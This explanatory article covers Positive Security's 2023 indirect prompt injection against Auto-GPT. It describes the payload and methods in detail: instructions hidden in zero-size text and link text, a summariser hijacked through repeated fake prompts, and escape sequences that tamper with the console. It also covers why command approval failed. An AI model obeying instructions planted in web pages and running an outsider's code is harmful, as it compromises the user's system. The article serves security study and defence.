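# Prompt injection against Auto-GPT and other early autonomous agent frameworks

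## What was Auto-GPT, and what is prompt injection?

Auto-GPT is an open-source program that lets a large language model, a system trained to continue text, pursue a goal over many steps with little human help. The user types a goal in ordinary English. The program then has the model search the web, read pages, write files and run code until the model marks the task as complete or the user stops it. Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, published it on 30 March 2023. In June of that year, the firm Positive Security planted instructions in a web page, had Auto-GPT read the page, and got the program to run code the firm had chosen. *Hacking Auto-GPT and escaping its docker container* (Positive Security, 2023) describes the attack and clearly explains how the program worked.

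The attack uses prompt injection, which means placing text in a model's input that makes the model follow the text's author instead of the developer or the user. Prompt injection works on many kinds of software, but it could do more harm in Auto-GPT than in a chatbot because Auto-GPT turned the model's output directly into commands that ran on a computer.

### Origins and reception

Richards ran a small company called Significant Gravitas. *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023) reported that the company applied software techniques from video games to other fields. Auto-GPT had no language model of its own, so it called OpenAI's GPT-4, then only weeks old, or the older GPT-3.5 over the internet, and OpenAI charged the user for every call.

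The program became the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub. A listing reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, gives it 150,880 stars, which GitHub users use to bookmark projects they like. The project has since dropped the hyphen from its name and become a commercial platform. According to AutoGPT's *Toran Bruce Richards*, a profile on the project's site, the original is among the most-starred repositories in GitHub's history. By the end of June 2023, more than 300 people had contributed code to it. Imitations and parallel efforts appeared within weeks. The best known was BabyAGI, by the Seattle investor Yohei Nakajima. Its original version planned tasks but did not carry them out.

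People posted videos and accounts of Auto-GPT researching products, preparing podcasts and debugging software, but it was much less dependable than these suggested. Positive Security found that it could easily get stuck on a rather simple task, run in an infinite loop or lose track of its goal. *DANA* (2024), a paper on a rival design for agents, described Auto-GPT as slow, expensive and useful only for jobs slightly too tedious for a person but not complex enough for the program to get stuck. The project's own front page, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, called the software "just an experiment" and asked anyone who got good results from it in a complex business setting to share them.

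### One turn of the loop

Auto-GPT is an early example of an agent, a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result before choosing the next one. The agent framework is the ordinary software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its chosen actions and returns the results. Almost everything that Richards and the other contributors wrote is part of the framework.

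At the start of a turn, the framework expands the user's goal into a much longer prompt. Weng (2023), a survey of agents built on language models, includes the template from an early version. The template begins with the agent's name and role, followed by the user's numbered goals, constraints, a list of commands the model may request, advice on self-criticism and a required reply format. It includes an instruction to make decisions "independently without seeking user assistance" and a warning that the model's short-term memory holds only about 4,000 words, so it should save important information to files immediately.

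*Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes reconstructing the prompt of an early version and entering it into GPT-4 by hand. The prompt gave the model a single goal, to write a short story about flowers. GPT-4 replied in JSON, a text format with named fields that ordinary software can read reliably. The reply had a "thoughts" part, which contained the model's idea of the task, its reasoning, a bulleted plan, a criticism of the plan and a sentence for the user. It also had a "command" part, which named exactly one action with its arguments, in this case a Google search for types of flowers and their meanings.

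The thoughts were meant to improve the choice of command and had no direct effect on the computer. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (2023), which tested agents of this type on simulated online tasks, compared the thoughts to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The framework extracted the command from the JSON, looked up the function of that name and ran it. Extracting the command was fragile enough that, as Weng observed, a lot of Auto-GPT's code did nothing but parse the model's replies.

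By default, Auto-GPT showed each command to the user and waited for approval before running it. A setting called continuous mode ran commands without approval. The command's output was then added to the context, which is all the text the model receives when it chooses its next action. In the flower example, the context now contained a list of roses and their meanings (white for purity, yellow for jealousy) and a request to determine the next command. The model replied that it had learned some meanings and could use them for story ideas, and it asked for a second agent to come up with the ideas.

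Even in that normal exchange, text from the web entered the context and the model's next action depended on it, which is what an attacker needs. This behaviour is intended, because an agent that ignored its search results would be useless. User input, the model's earlier thoughts and the output of every command also accumulated in the context, so a passage from a web page could influence which commands the model chose several turns later.

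### What the model could do

Auto-GPT version 0.4.2, released on 19 June 2023, gave the model twenty commands by default. Positive Security published the full list, which is grouped below.

| Effect | Commands |
|---|---|
| Bring in text from the web | `google`, `browse_website`, `get_text_summary`, `get_hyperlinks` |
| Change files | `write_to_file`, `append_to_file`, `replace_in_file`, `delete_file` |
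| Run code | `execute_python_file`, `execute_python_code` |
| Look at existing files | `list_files`, `read_file` |
| Analyse, improve or test code | `analyze_code`, `improve_code`, `write_tests` |
| Manage further agents | `start_agent`, `message_agent`, `list_agents`, `delete_agent` |
| End the task | `task_complete` |

The top three rows matter most for security. The web commands supplied untrusted text, meaning text that someone other than the user or the developer could write. Even `google`, which actually queried DuckDuckGo, returned short descriptions that the owners of the listed sites could influence. The file commands operated in one folder, the workspace, and the framework was meant to refuse any path outside it. The two Python commands ran whatever program the model named or wrote. `execute_python_code` saved the model's code as a file and then ran it.

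File downloads and direct access to the system's command line were off by default, but a user could turn them on by changing a line in the settings. Plugins could also connect the agent to incoming email. Earlier versions had offered a somewhat different set of actions, including posting a tweet and copying a whole code repository from the internet.

The danger came from combining the commands on the list, none of which looks reckless by itself for a program meant to do research and write software. A model that had just read a stranger's web page could write and run a Python program in its next action.

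Auto-GPT was designed to run programs of the model's choice. This feature became a vulnerability when a program's content came from an outsider instead of the user's goal. It then allowed arbitrary code execution, which means that an attacker can run any program on the victim's system. Security engineers rank this among the worst outcomes because the attacker's program can read, alter or delete whatever the system lets it reach.

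The usual precaution against code that might misbehave is to run it in a container, an isolated environment with access only to the files and resources it is given. Auto-GPT's users could create one with Docker. AutoGPT's documentation describes a setup for developers in which one command creates the container when the program starts and removes it when the program stops, but the program's data remain in a folder. A container protects the computer it runs on, called the host, only to the extent that the two share nothing important.

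### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the injected instructions into the application. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) gave a harmless example in *Prompt injection*. He used a prompt that told GPT-3 to translate whatever followed into French and return the result as JSON. As the text to translate, he supplied a request to use the speech of an eighteenth-century pirate instead, followed by a sentence about a security hole. GPT-3 returned JSON as instructed, but the sentence inside it was in pirate speech rather than French.

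*Ignore Previous Prompt*, an early study of such attacks, distinguished attacks meant to make the model produce text of the attacker's choosing from attacks meant to make it reveal the developer's hidden instructions. The paper noted that people with no expertise could carry out either kind by trial and error.

Kai Greshake and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which the attacker puts instructions in material that the model will retrieve, instead of giving them to the model directly. Mark Riedl, an academic, added a line to his own profile page in white text on a white background, so that human visitors would not see it. He addressed the line to Bing, Microsoft's search engine with a built-in language model, with an instruction to mention that he was an expert on time travel. Willison reported that Bing then called Riedl a time travel expert when it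 answered questions about him. Users who asked had done nothing unusual and could not tell from the answer that hidden text had influenced it.

Auto-GPT was vulnerable to both direct and indirect prompt injection. Direct injection matters little here, because the user was normally also the owner and could already give the agent any goal. Indirect injection is more important because it let a third party give the agent instructions.

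A model can obey a sentence in a document it was only supposed to process because of how applications call it. In the translation example, the developer's instruction and the user's text are separate strings in the program, but the program joins them and sends the result as one prompt. The model then computes a likely continuation of the whole text. The software enforces no distinction between text to obey and text only to read. The model has to infer from the wording which sentences are instructions, and an attacker can write sentences that look exactly like instructions.

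Programmers had largely solved a similar problem in databases, called SQL injection. In this attack, someone types fragments of database code into a field of a web form, such as the name field, and a poorly written program includes them in its own query. The remedy is to send the query and the name separately, so that the database never interprets the name as code. In September 2022 Willison wanted GPT-3 to work the same way, with one parameter for the instructions and others for the data, but he did not know whether anyone could build that on a large language model. A reader pointed him to an OpenAI model that already accepted an instruction and an input separately, but injections placed in the input still worked on it.

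GPT-4 partly separated the developer's instructions from the user's text by putting the instructions in a "system prompt" and the user's text in another slot. Willison tried the pirate trick on it and succeeded after some experimentation. He wrote a user message that resembled a conversation, with a new system instruction followed by the beginning of the assistant's answer, and GPT-4 continued in pirate English. The slots helped the model tell the developer's instructions from the user's text, but both still reached it as text, so a user could imitate the developer's instructions.

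Auto-GPT's context was a harder case than the translator's because it mixed the user's goal, the framework's rules, the model's earlier reasoning and material from the web. The model used all of it to choose the next command.

### The warnings of April 2023

Willison warned of the danger in his post of 14 April 2023, about two weeks after Auto-GPT's release. He thought prompt injection hardly mattered in an application that only shows its output to the person who typed the input, since a translator that talks like a pirate hurts nobody. But he wrote that it becomes "a genuinely dangerous vulnerability" in systems that let a model make requests to other services, run searches and even execute the code it generates. His examples were Auto-GPT, ChatGPT's plugins and ReAct, a pattern for alternating a model's reasoning with actions.

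His examples involved other systems. He described an email assistant that might obey a message telling it to forward the user's most interesting emails to a stranger and then delete them. He also showed ChatGPT, using a plugin he had written, pulling customer records from a database and putting them into a web link that would send them to an attacker. He typed the instruction for this himself and only hypothesized that a real attacker would plant it in an email.

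VentureBeat, a technology news site, covered the post the following week but misreported one point. It credited Willison with an injection "guaranteed to work 100% of the time", when he had written that he knew of no *defence* with such a guarantee. The article's other sources are more useful. Bob Ippolito, a software entrepreneur, had predicted on Twitter that the near-term trouble with tools like Auto-GPT would come from planted data that gets the agent to leak secrets, such as the keys to paid services, or manipulates its responses. Dan Shiebler of the security company Abnormal Security described a hypothetical case in which a private investigator's firm connects Auto-GPT to its internal database and has it collect everything it can find about a person. That person, knowing this, puts up a website with text telling the agent to forget its instructions and email them the contents of the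 database.

In a note on GitHub, a developer warned Auto-GPT's users that an agent given one task could find a document in its web search and end up doing another, such as deleting the user's files or sending their bitcoin to a thief. The developer recommended using Docker to limit which files the agent could reach, but added that the agent could still be diverted from its task inside the container. The developer also rejected the popular idea of having a second model screen the text for attacks, because the second model would have the same weakness as the first, and chose not to publish a working example.

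The April warnings were based on how Auto-GPT was built. Willison's came closest to what followed because he mentioned the execution of generated code. Ippolito was concerned about stolen data, and the GitHub note described an agent misusing its access. None of them attacked Auto-GPT, so it remained unclear whether a model that often failed to carry out its user's instructions would carry out an attacker's more reliably. Positive Security began experimenting with the program on 7 June and had a reliable attack a week later.

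## How did a web page make Auto-GPT run an attacker's code?

On 29 June 2023, the firm Positive Security published a demonstration in which a user asks Auto-GPT to do something harmless, such as summarize a web page. The page contains an instruction to run a short program.

The testers found it "trivially easy" to get GPT-4 to attempt the instructions on the page. Getting it to follow them exactly was much harder, and the code had to be exact because a program with one wrong character in a web address fetches nothing. The attacker's text passed through a language model twice before reaching the Python interpreter. First a model summarised the page, and then a model copied the code into a command. Either step could change the text, and the testers spent most of their effort getting it through both unaltered.

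### Hiding the instruction

Positive Security attacked Auto-GPT through its `browse_website` command. The testers set the malicious text's font size to zero and filled the visible part of the attack page with a frame displaying a different page, so a person who opened the attack page saw nothing odd. Auto-GPT's code extracted the page's text, including the malicious text with a font size of zero.

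The testers say they hid the text only "for some added flavor", and the attack did not depend on it. A user who gives a page to an agent to avoid reading it may never open the page. Hiding the text would help against a user who glanced at the page first.

An attacker also has to get the agent to visit the page. In the demonstration, the user named the page in the task. The testers also looked for a way to lure an agent that was working on something else. Auto-GPT tended to run a web search whenever it hit an error or needed more information, so an attacker might have reached it by buying an advertisement for a common search term. However, DuckDuckGo returned no sponsored results in the testers' searches. The testers did not measure how often an agent with an unrelated task would visit a malicious page, which would matter a good deal for judging the danger to ordinary users.

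### The summary in the way

The model that chose Auto-GPT's commands received a summary of the web page, not the page itself. The `browse_website` command took an address and a question about the page. In an early version copied to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, it returned an answer "gathered from website", followed by at most five links. A separate call to a language model wrote that answer, using a prompt that asked for a concise summary of the text, including anything that could help with the question.

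Auto-GPT summarised web pages to save space. A contributor explained on GitHub that it split a page that was too long into pieces of up to 3,000 tokens (fragments of words), which left about 1,000 tokens for the reply. By default, GPT-3.5 summarised each piece. The framework then joined the summaries and had the model summarise them again. The contributor generated the final summary of one page three times, because the model's output varied even when the page and the question stayed the same.

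The summary made it harder for an attacker to pass specific instructions to Auto-GPT. If a page told the reader to run a program and then gave the program, a fair summary could say only that the page asked the reader to run a program, leaving out the program itself. Positive Security called the summary by far the biggest problem in conveying specific instructions from a website, and the testers did not recognise the problem at first.

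The protection was accidental and covered only attacks that needed exact wording. An instruction to delete every file in the workspace keeps its meaning when paraphrased, as does the request people had imagined in April, to email a database. Positive Security did not test such attacks, but it had found that the model readily tried to follow instructions on a page, so a summary that repeated the request might well have been enough.

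An early copy of the summarising code, also on Hugging Face, saved the raw text of each piece in the program's long-term memory alongside its summary. In at least that version, the attacker's exact words stayed in the system after summarising. Positive Security's attack did not use this stored text, and the developers had reworked the memory system by version 0.4.0.

### Two ways past the summary

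The easier route was through the page's links. Auto-GPT copied the address and visible text of the first five links on the page into the command's result. Ordinary program code did the copying, so no model rewrote the text. An attacker could therefore put the whole instruction, including the code, in the text of a link, and the model that chose commands would receive it word for word. Positive Security used this method in its demonstration video.

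An agent doing research needs the list of links to know where a page leads, and a paraphrased address would be useless. Link text is normally a few words long, which may be why nobody thought of it as a way to deliver a program.

The other way was to use prompt injection on the summariser. Auto-GPT's source code is public, so the testers knew the summarising prompt word for word. The prompt contained an instruction to summarise, then the page's text in quotation marks, then a heading under which the model was to write. The testers wrote page text that closed the quotation marks early, then added the heading and a finished summary, which was the exact string they wanted the model to return. They followed this with imitations of the whole prompt, each with the same string as the text to summarise. In two of these, they added that the instruction had changed from summarising the text to repeating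 it. The last imitation stopped before its summary, so Auto-GPT's own closing quotation marks completed the pattern and the model was left to write the summary.

Every summary in the text was identical to the passage it summarised, so the model was most likely to continue by repeating the passage. Positive Security says the trick works because language models tend to fall into loops when a prompt contains a lot of repetition. The firm's test string ended in a long random identifier, which a model would not produce by paraphrasing. The firm calls the method "quite reliable" but gives no success rate.

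Willison's imitation conversation had deceived GPT-4 in much the same way. The summariser had no commands and could only write summaries, but the attacker could still exploit it because the framework passed its output to a model that did have commands.

Auto-GPT's summariser, a model placed between the web page and the agent, followed instructions on the page. This also lends some support to the GitHub note's objection to having a second model screen untrusted text. However, the summariser was not built to detect attacks, so its failure does not prove that a purpose-built detector would fail too.

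*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) studies such attacks on agents that use the web and attributes them to mixing instructions and data in one context. Auto-GPT did this twice for every page it read, first in the summariser's prompt and then in the main context. Removing the links from the result would have blocked only the easier of the two attack routes.

### What the instruction had to contain

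The testers first assumed that GPT-4 would need a reason to run a stranger's program. In one version of the page, they claimed that the contents were encoded and that the reader had to download and run a script to decode them. GPT-4 tended to ignore the script and write its own program, which fetched the page and tried to decode it from base64, a common way of encoding data as text. In another version, they claimed that the page was inaccessible without running some code. GPT-4 responded with a commented script that demonstrated the basic use of a well-known Python library for fetching web pages.

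Both replies were sensible answers to the problem described in the cover story. The story led the model to use its extensive knowledge of decoding text and opening websites. Positive Security concluded that the story was a distraction and worked against the attack.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the testers tried the cover stories before they understood the summarising step. If the summariser had dropped the script, the main model had nothing to copy and would have had to write something of its own, whatever the cover story. Positive Security does not report trying a cover story again once it could deliver exact text. Its results do indicate that a cover story was unnecessary, because a direct instruction with no explanation was enough once the summary was no longer an obstacle.

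Telling Auto-GPT which command to use for a particular action also helped, because the model then didn't have to work out which of its twenty commands matched a general request. The command names, like the summarising prompt, were public.

After some experimenting, the testers found that the most powerful sequence in version 0.4.0, running inside a Docker container with the default settings, was to write a Python file with `write_to_file` and run it with `execute_python_file`. They also considered overwriting Auto-GPT's own program files, downloading a script and using the system's command line, but the default settings ruled these out. These limits hardly hindered the attack, because Auto-GPT routinely wrote and ran files.

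When the page contained commands to write a file and then run it, the model often skipped to the second and tried to run a file that did not exist yet. With only the command to write the file, the model wrote it and then very reliably ran it as its next action, using the correct filename, although nothing in the context had mentioned running it.

Positive Security thought that the longer instruction confused the model. Auto-GPT's developers had seen similar behaviour with no attacker involved. In *Add command for directly executing python code*, the contributor erik-megarad (2023) wrote that Auto-GPT "very, very frequently" tried to run Python. It usually tried to execute a file that probably did not exist, then wrote the file, then executed it. The two-part instruction may therefore have triggered an existing habit of jumping ahead more than it confused the model. This habit also makes it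 less surprising that the model ran the file unprompted. Auto-GPT nearly always ran a Python file after writing it, so the attacker only had to start a routine that the model would finish.

### GPT-4's objection to one function

GPT-4 tended to edit the code it copied, so the testers wanted the code on the page to be as short as possible. They wrote a tiny program that only downloaded a second program and ran it. The second program could be as long and harmful as they liked, because GPT-4 would never process it and so could not alter it.

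The first versions of the attack program downloaded a second program and ran it with `eval`, a Python function that executes text as code. Programming guides warn against using `eval` on untrusted text. GPT-4 sometimes changed the first program to print the second instead of running it, and sometimes tried to replace `eval` with `literal_eval`, a safer function that accepts only plain values such as numbers and lists. Either change made the attack fail.

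The testers then rewrote the program without `eval`. The new version had the operating system fetch the second program with a standard download tool and feed it straight into Python. The effect was the same, and GPT-4 never objected. Positive Security inferred that the earlier objections came from the many warnings against `eval` in the model's training data, "rather than a deeper understanding of the security context the model was operating in".

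The comparison is good but limited. Both versions fetched an unseen program from a stranger's server and ran it, so a model responding to that danger should have treated them alike. Changing only the first would fit a reaction to a notorious function name. The attempt to use `literal_eval` also fits that explanation, because it is the standard correction in programming advice but makes no sense in a program meant to run downloaded code.

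Printing the second program is harder to explain as a reflex. Careful programmers look at unfamiliar code before running it, so this step suggests that the model connected `eval` with the risk of executing something it had not seen. But the precaution would have been imperfect, because printing the program would have put more of the attacker's text into the model's context.

The comparison may also be weak evidence. Positive Security does not say how many times it ran either version, or how often "sometimes" was. If GPT-4 altered the code in one run out of five regardless of how the code was written, there would still be about a one in nine chance of ten runs in a row leaving it unaltered. The two versions also differed in more than the reputation of a function. The second moved the dangerous step out of Python and into a system command, so GPT-4 may not have recognized what it did. Software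 projects also commonly publish installation instructions that download a script and immediately run it, so GPT-4's training data probably included harmless examples of the pattern.

A better test would use the same code and vary whether the user or a web page requested it. If GPT-4 edited `eval` equally often in both cases, the objection would not depend on the source of the instruction. The testers were trying to build a working attack and did not run this experiment. Their explanation is still the most likely one, but it covers only two programs, and they had no need to look for others once the second worked.

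The kind of objection GPT-4 made matters more for Auto-GPT's users. It edited a line of code, as it might have corrected any programmer's bad habit. Positive Security reports no run in which the model told the user that a web page was giving it instructions.

### One run, turn by turn

The trace below combines the steps that Positive Security described for Auto-GPT 0.4.0. The attacker's instruction is in the text of a link. We assume that the user approves each command or has approved them in advance.

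1. The context holds the framework's rules, the list of commands and the user's goal of summarising a page at a given address. The model chooses `browse_website` with that address and a question about the page. The framework opens the page and extracts its text, has the separate model call summarise it, and attaches the first five links unchanged.

2. The summary and the links enter the context. The text of one link is an instruction to use `write_to_file` to save a short program under a name that ends in `.py`, the ending for Python files. The model chooses `write_to_file` and copies the program into the command's arguments. The framework checks that the file belongs in the workspace, which it does, and saves it.

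3. The result of the write enters the context. Nothing there asks for the file to be run. The model chooses `execute_python_file` with the right filename. The framework starts Python, and the short program downloads the attacker's second program and runs it.

4. If the second program lets Auto-GPT continue, anything it prints enters the context as the output of a command. The attacker could use this to steer the model further, or print something innocuous and let it finish the summary. In Positive Security's demonstration the second program stopped Auto-GPT instead, as part of its route to the host.

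Each of these commands would have passed a check on its own, because the problem was the source of the program's text, which the framework did not record. By the third turn, the file in the workspace looked like any other program the model had written for its own use.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey with a case study of Auto-GPT, finds that web and code commands were still available to the same agent after the attack. It covers versions from 0.4.3 onwards, the first of which was released a day before Positive Security published.

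### From two commands to one

Version 0.4.1 shortened the attack by introducing `execute_python_code`, which combined writing the file and running it. A page could now name that single command, and the second and third turns of the trace became one. The model could no longer run the file too early, and the attack no longer relied on it to run the file unprompted. A user who approved commands individually also had one fewer chance to stop the attack.

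On 5 June, erik-megarad proposed the command, independently of Positive Security's work, to spare users the three-step routine. That routine was slow and cost money at every call, and the agent often had to repeat it because the code usually contained errors. He estimated an efficiency gain of more than 200 per cent, which fits a drop from three steps to one. The project accepted the change on 9 June, two days after the testers began their experiments and five days before they reported anything. According to Auto-GPT's *Tags*, its dated list of versions, 0.4.0 came out on 5 June and 0.4.1 on 19 June.

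In his proposal's sample run, he asked an agent named MathGPT for the square root of 213,949. The model wrote a three-line program and requested `execute_python_code`. After he approved the request, the framework saved the program in the workspace, ran it and returned 462.546. The framework would have handled an attacker's program the same way, since only the text of the command's argument would differ. A program that downloads something from the internet is also not unusual for an agent that does research.

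Positive Security's two-command sequence could make Auto-GPT 0.4.0 run an attacker's code in Docker. The release notes for 0.4.1 list more reliable Python execution as a highlight, along with a new ability to create or run Python code inside a Docker installation. Read literally, this would mean that 0.4.0 was safe in Docker. The command added in 0.4.1 made the existing attack more direct and, through a separate mistake in how it handled filenames, opened another way to the host.

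### What the success rate measures

Positive Security spent about one day improving the payload and reports that the improved version worked more than 90 per cent of the time. This is the only figure for the attack's reliability, and it comes from the people who built the attack.

The firm does not state how many runs the figure is based on. Ten successes in ten attempts would fit the claim, but an attack that works 75% of the time would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of succeeding in all ten. The firm also gives a single figure for the whole payload and does not break it down by Auto-GPT version or by how the text got past the summary.

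Positive Security's account probably describes a configuration that many users did not have. It discusses GPT-4 throughout, but *Release v0.4.4* (Pwuts, 2023) shows that Auto-GPT's main model defaulted to GPT-3.5-turbo until 11 July, when the default changed to GPT-4 with a warning that it cost about twenty times as much. Anyone who installed Auto-GPT in June and kept the default settings would have had GPT-3.5-turbo choosing commands. That model might have copied the attacker's code less accurately or raised fewer objections to it. Positive Security gives no separate result for GPT-3.5-turbo.

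From version 0.4.4, Auto-GPT used GPT-4 to select commands and the cheaper, less capable GPT-3.5-turbo for jobs such as summarising. An injection aimed at the summariser would have to work on GPT-3.5-turbo, and the instruction it delivered would have to work on GPT-4. Both models came from OpenAI, so the result is weak evidence about models from other companies. The payload would not have worked unchanged on another framework, because it relied on Auto-GPT's command names and on how `browse_website` returned its results.

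None of this makes the attack doubtful. A much lower success rate would still be serious for a program that runs code on people's computers, and one day is very little effort. Like the testers, an attacker can install a free copy of the program and try wordings until one works before publishing the page, so victims encounter wording that has already worked in testing.

Auto-GPT was unreliable, and the warnings in April had left open whether it would work any better for an attacker than for its user. It did, probably because the attacker's task was easier. Users gave Auto-GPT broad goals that required dozens of correct decisions in a row, while the attacker needed it to run only one or two commands and supplied every detail. The attack also depended on the user, who by default had to approve each command before it ran.

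## Why did asking the user to approve commands not prevent this?

Positive Security listed every version of Auto-GPT as affected if the user authorised the malicious command, either when it came up or in advance. The developers had built the interface around approval because the agent tended to stray from its task, and a person watching could stop it. An attack is harder to catch than a straying agent because the attacker can choose a command that looks like ordinary work.

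### Three ways to run the program

In the default mode, Auto-GPT printed the model's thoughts and its chosen command, then waited for the user. Typing `y` ran that one command, and typing `y -N` approved the next N commands at once. In continuous mode, Auto-GPT ran every command without asking.

The user carried the risk in all three modes, and the project's disclaimer made users responsible for ensuring that actions based on the software's output complied with laws and ethical standards. A user who approved commands one at a time was the last check on each command. With `y -N`, the user gave up that check for commands the model had not chosen yet, and in continuous mode the user gave it up for the whole run. Auto-GPT's documentation marked continuous mode with a skull, called it "potentially dangerous" and advised against using it. Positive Security also noted that continuous mode could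 quickly run up a sizeable bill with OpenAI.

`y -N` was a tempting compromise for goals that took dozens of commands, because it saved typing and still seemed to limit what the agent could do.

### A plan made before the page was read

In Positive Security's demonstration, the testers played a naive user who trusted Auto-GPT to follow the three-step plan it had outlined after its first instruction.

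The model didn't have to follow that plan, which was only part of its thoughts. `y -N` approved the next N commands, whatever they turned out to be, and once the page's text was in the context, the next command could come from the page instead of the plan.

In version 0.4.0, the attack took three commands: open the page, write the file and run it. A user who typed `y -3` to cover a three-step plan would have approved the whole attack before the model read the page. From version 0.4.1, `y -2` was enough to approve it.

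Users could not avoid this by reserving `y -N` for tasks that did not seem to need the internet. Auto-GPT tended to search the web after an error, so a batch of approved commands could include a search and then a page visit that the user had not expected.

Approving in advance might work better if users approved kinds of action instead of a set number of actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this by having 113 people without a professional software background supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action as it came up. Another first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

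The group with standing rules blocked a smaller share of the unrequested actions, by 20 percentage points, than the group that judged every action separately, which still let through about 40%. Members of the group with standing rules had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they made most decisions when the agent acted, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, a person approved 133 at the time. Yan's simulated agent overstepped without any attacker involved, so the result is about how people supervise agents rather than about prompt injection. The standing rules still gave people more control than `y -N`, which could not exclude any kind of command.

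### Coloured messages in the console

A user who approved commands one at a time relied on the console, the text window where Auto-GPT printed its messages. Auto-GPT coloured its system messages by type, and the testers found that a web page could interfere with these colours.

Terminals treat certain character sequences, called ANSI escape sequences, as instructions to change the text's colour, move the cursor or clear the screen. The model replied in JSON, which can represent these sequences in ordinary characters. The testers got the model to repeat a sequence written this way in its thoughts. When the framework decoded the reply, the characters became a real escape sequence, and the terminal changed colour.

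An attacker might have used this to forge a system message telling the user to authorise the next several commands. The testers never managed to do so. They found it difficult to get a specific string into the model's thoughts, and their only screenshot shows the plan printed in green. They looked for a more reliable and extensive version but did not find one.

The flaw has its own CVE, a numbered public record of a software vulnerability. According to OSV's *CVE-2023-37275* (2023), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, a website could make misleading messages appear in the console by getting the model to "regurgitate" escape sequences. GitHub, which assigned the number, rated the flaw 3.1 out of 10, or low, assuming that an attack would be difficult, need the user's involvement and expose no confidential data. The rating covers only the misleading text, although a deceived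 user could then have approved something much worse. But nobody had demonstrated a forged message, so a low rating was reasonable.

According to Positive Security and the public record, an attacker exploiting this flaw first had to get the model to repeat the sequence. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* instead describes `browse_website` as passing a page's content directly to the console, with no need to hijack the model. The first account is almost certainly right, because the spelled-out characters became an escape sequence only when the framework decoded the model's reply. Printed straight from the page, they would have appeared as harmless text. The survey also describes the repair as a filter on the model's outputs, which fits Positive Security's account.

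The flaw was less dangerous because pages did not go straight to the console. If they had, an attacker could have written the forged message word for word. Instead, the attacker had to get the model to output the exact characters, and the testers managed only a change of colour.

### What a careful user could have noticed

Approval could have stopped the attack. Positive Security hid the instruction from people viewing the web page, but the approval prompt still had to show the malicious command, with the attacker's code in its arguments. A user who read the command could have refused it. Even a user who didn't know Python could have wondered why the agent needed to write a program to produce a summary.

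People do look for this kind of mismatch. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about AI agents that ask for permission. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 67.3% said they were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task, and 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

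Auto-GPT often wrote and ran Python, sometimes for tasks that didn't obviously need a program. A regular user would have approved many such commands, so it was hard to notice when an injected one didn't fit the task. If the task was to research a topic and write software about it, a command to run Python did fit.

A user who knew Python could have seen that the short program downloaded and ran another program. But that second program, which did the damage, never appeared in the approval prompt. To refuse, the user would have had to be suspicious of downloading and running code, which ordinary installation instructions often include.

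Version 0.4.0 showed the code only in the request to write the file. The next request, to run the file, gave just its name. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% of practitioners said they checked the file named in a request and 25.2% said they focused on the command or title. Users who checked just those details would have learned only that the request involved a Python file in the workspace.

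The model's thoughts, which Auto-GPT printed for the user just before asking for approval, were a poor guide too, because by then the model had read the attacker's page. Anthropic dealt with this problem when it built an automated reviewer for its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations before the reviewer sees a command, so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision.

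The earlier request to open the page gave the user even less reason to object. In the practitioner survey, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access, which normally changes nothing on the computer. But with an agent like Auto-GPT, reading a page could change what the agent did next. Refusing would have prevented the attack, but the user had asked for a summary of that page.

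### How people answer permission requests

Positive Security played the user itself and did not test how often real users would approve the command. The closest evidence comes from newer coding agents, which also ask before running commands.

Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

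In an experiment described in the same announcement, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An Auto-GPT user with a long task could expect dozens of prompts, and a malicious one might appear late in the task.

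The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them less careful than a developer with valuable files, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Anthropic also published the result to justify making its automated reviewer the default, and no outside group has reported repeating the experiment. The exact percentage may not apply to other users, but the decline over a session fits a long record of research showing that people heed security warnings less the more often they see them.

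Claude Code's users paid more attention to plans than to individual requests, rejecting 39% of plans and only 3% of requests. Some of those rejections were probably about how to do the work, not safety. Still, reviewing the plan carefully and then approving the steps quickly would have been a bad strategy with Auto-GPT, because the harmful step came from a page that the model read after making the plan.

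Many people avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, much like Auto-GPT's continuous mode. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's news report on an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions.

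Experienced users auto-approve more often, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting makes sense when an agent drifts off course over many steps, but it would have done little against this attack, because the attacker's program started as soon as Auto-GPT ran the command.

Surveys by researchers outside the company found similar habits. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so actual behaviour may well be worse.

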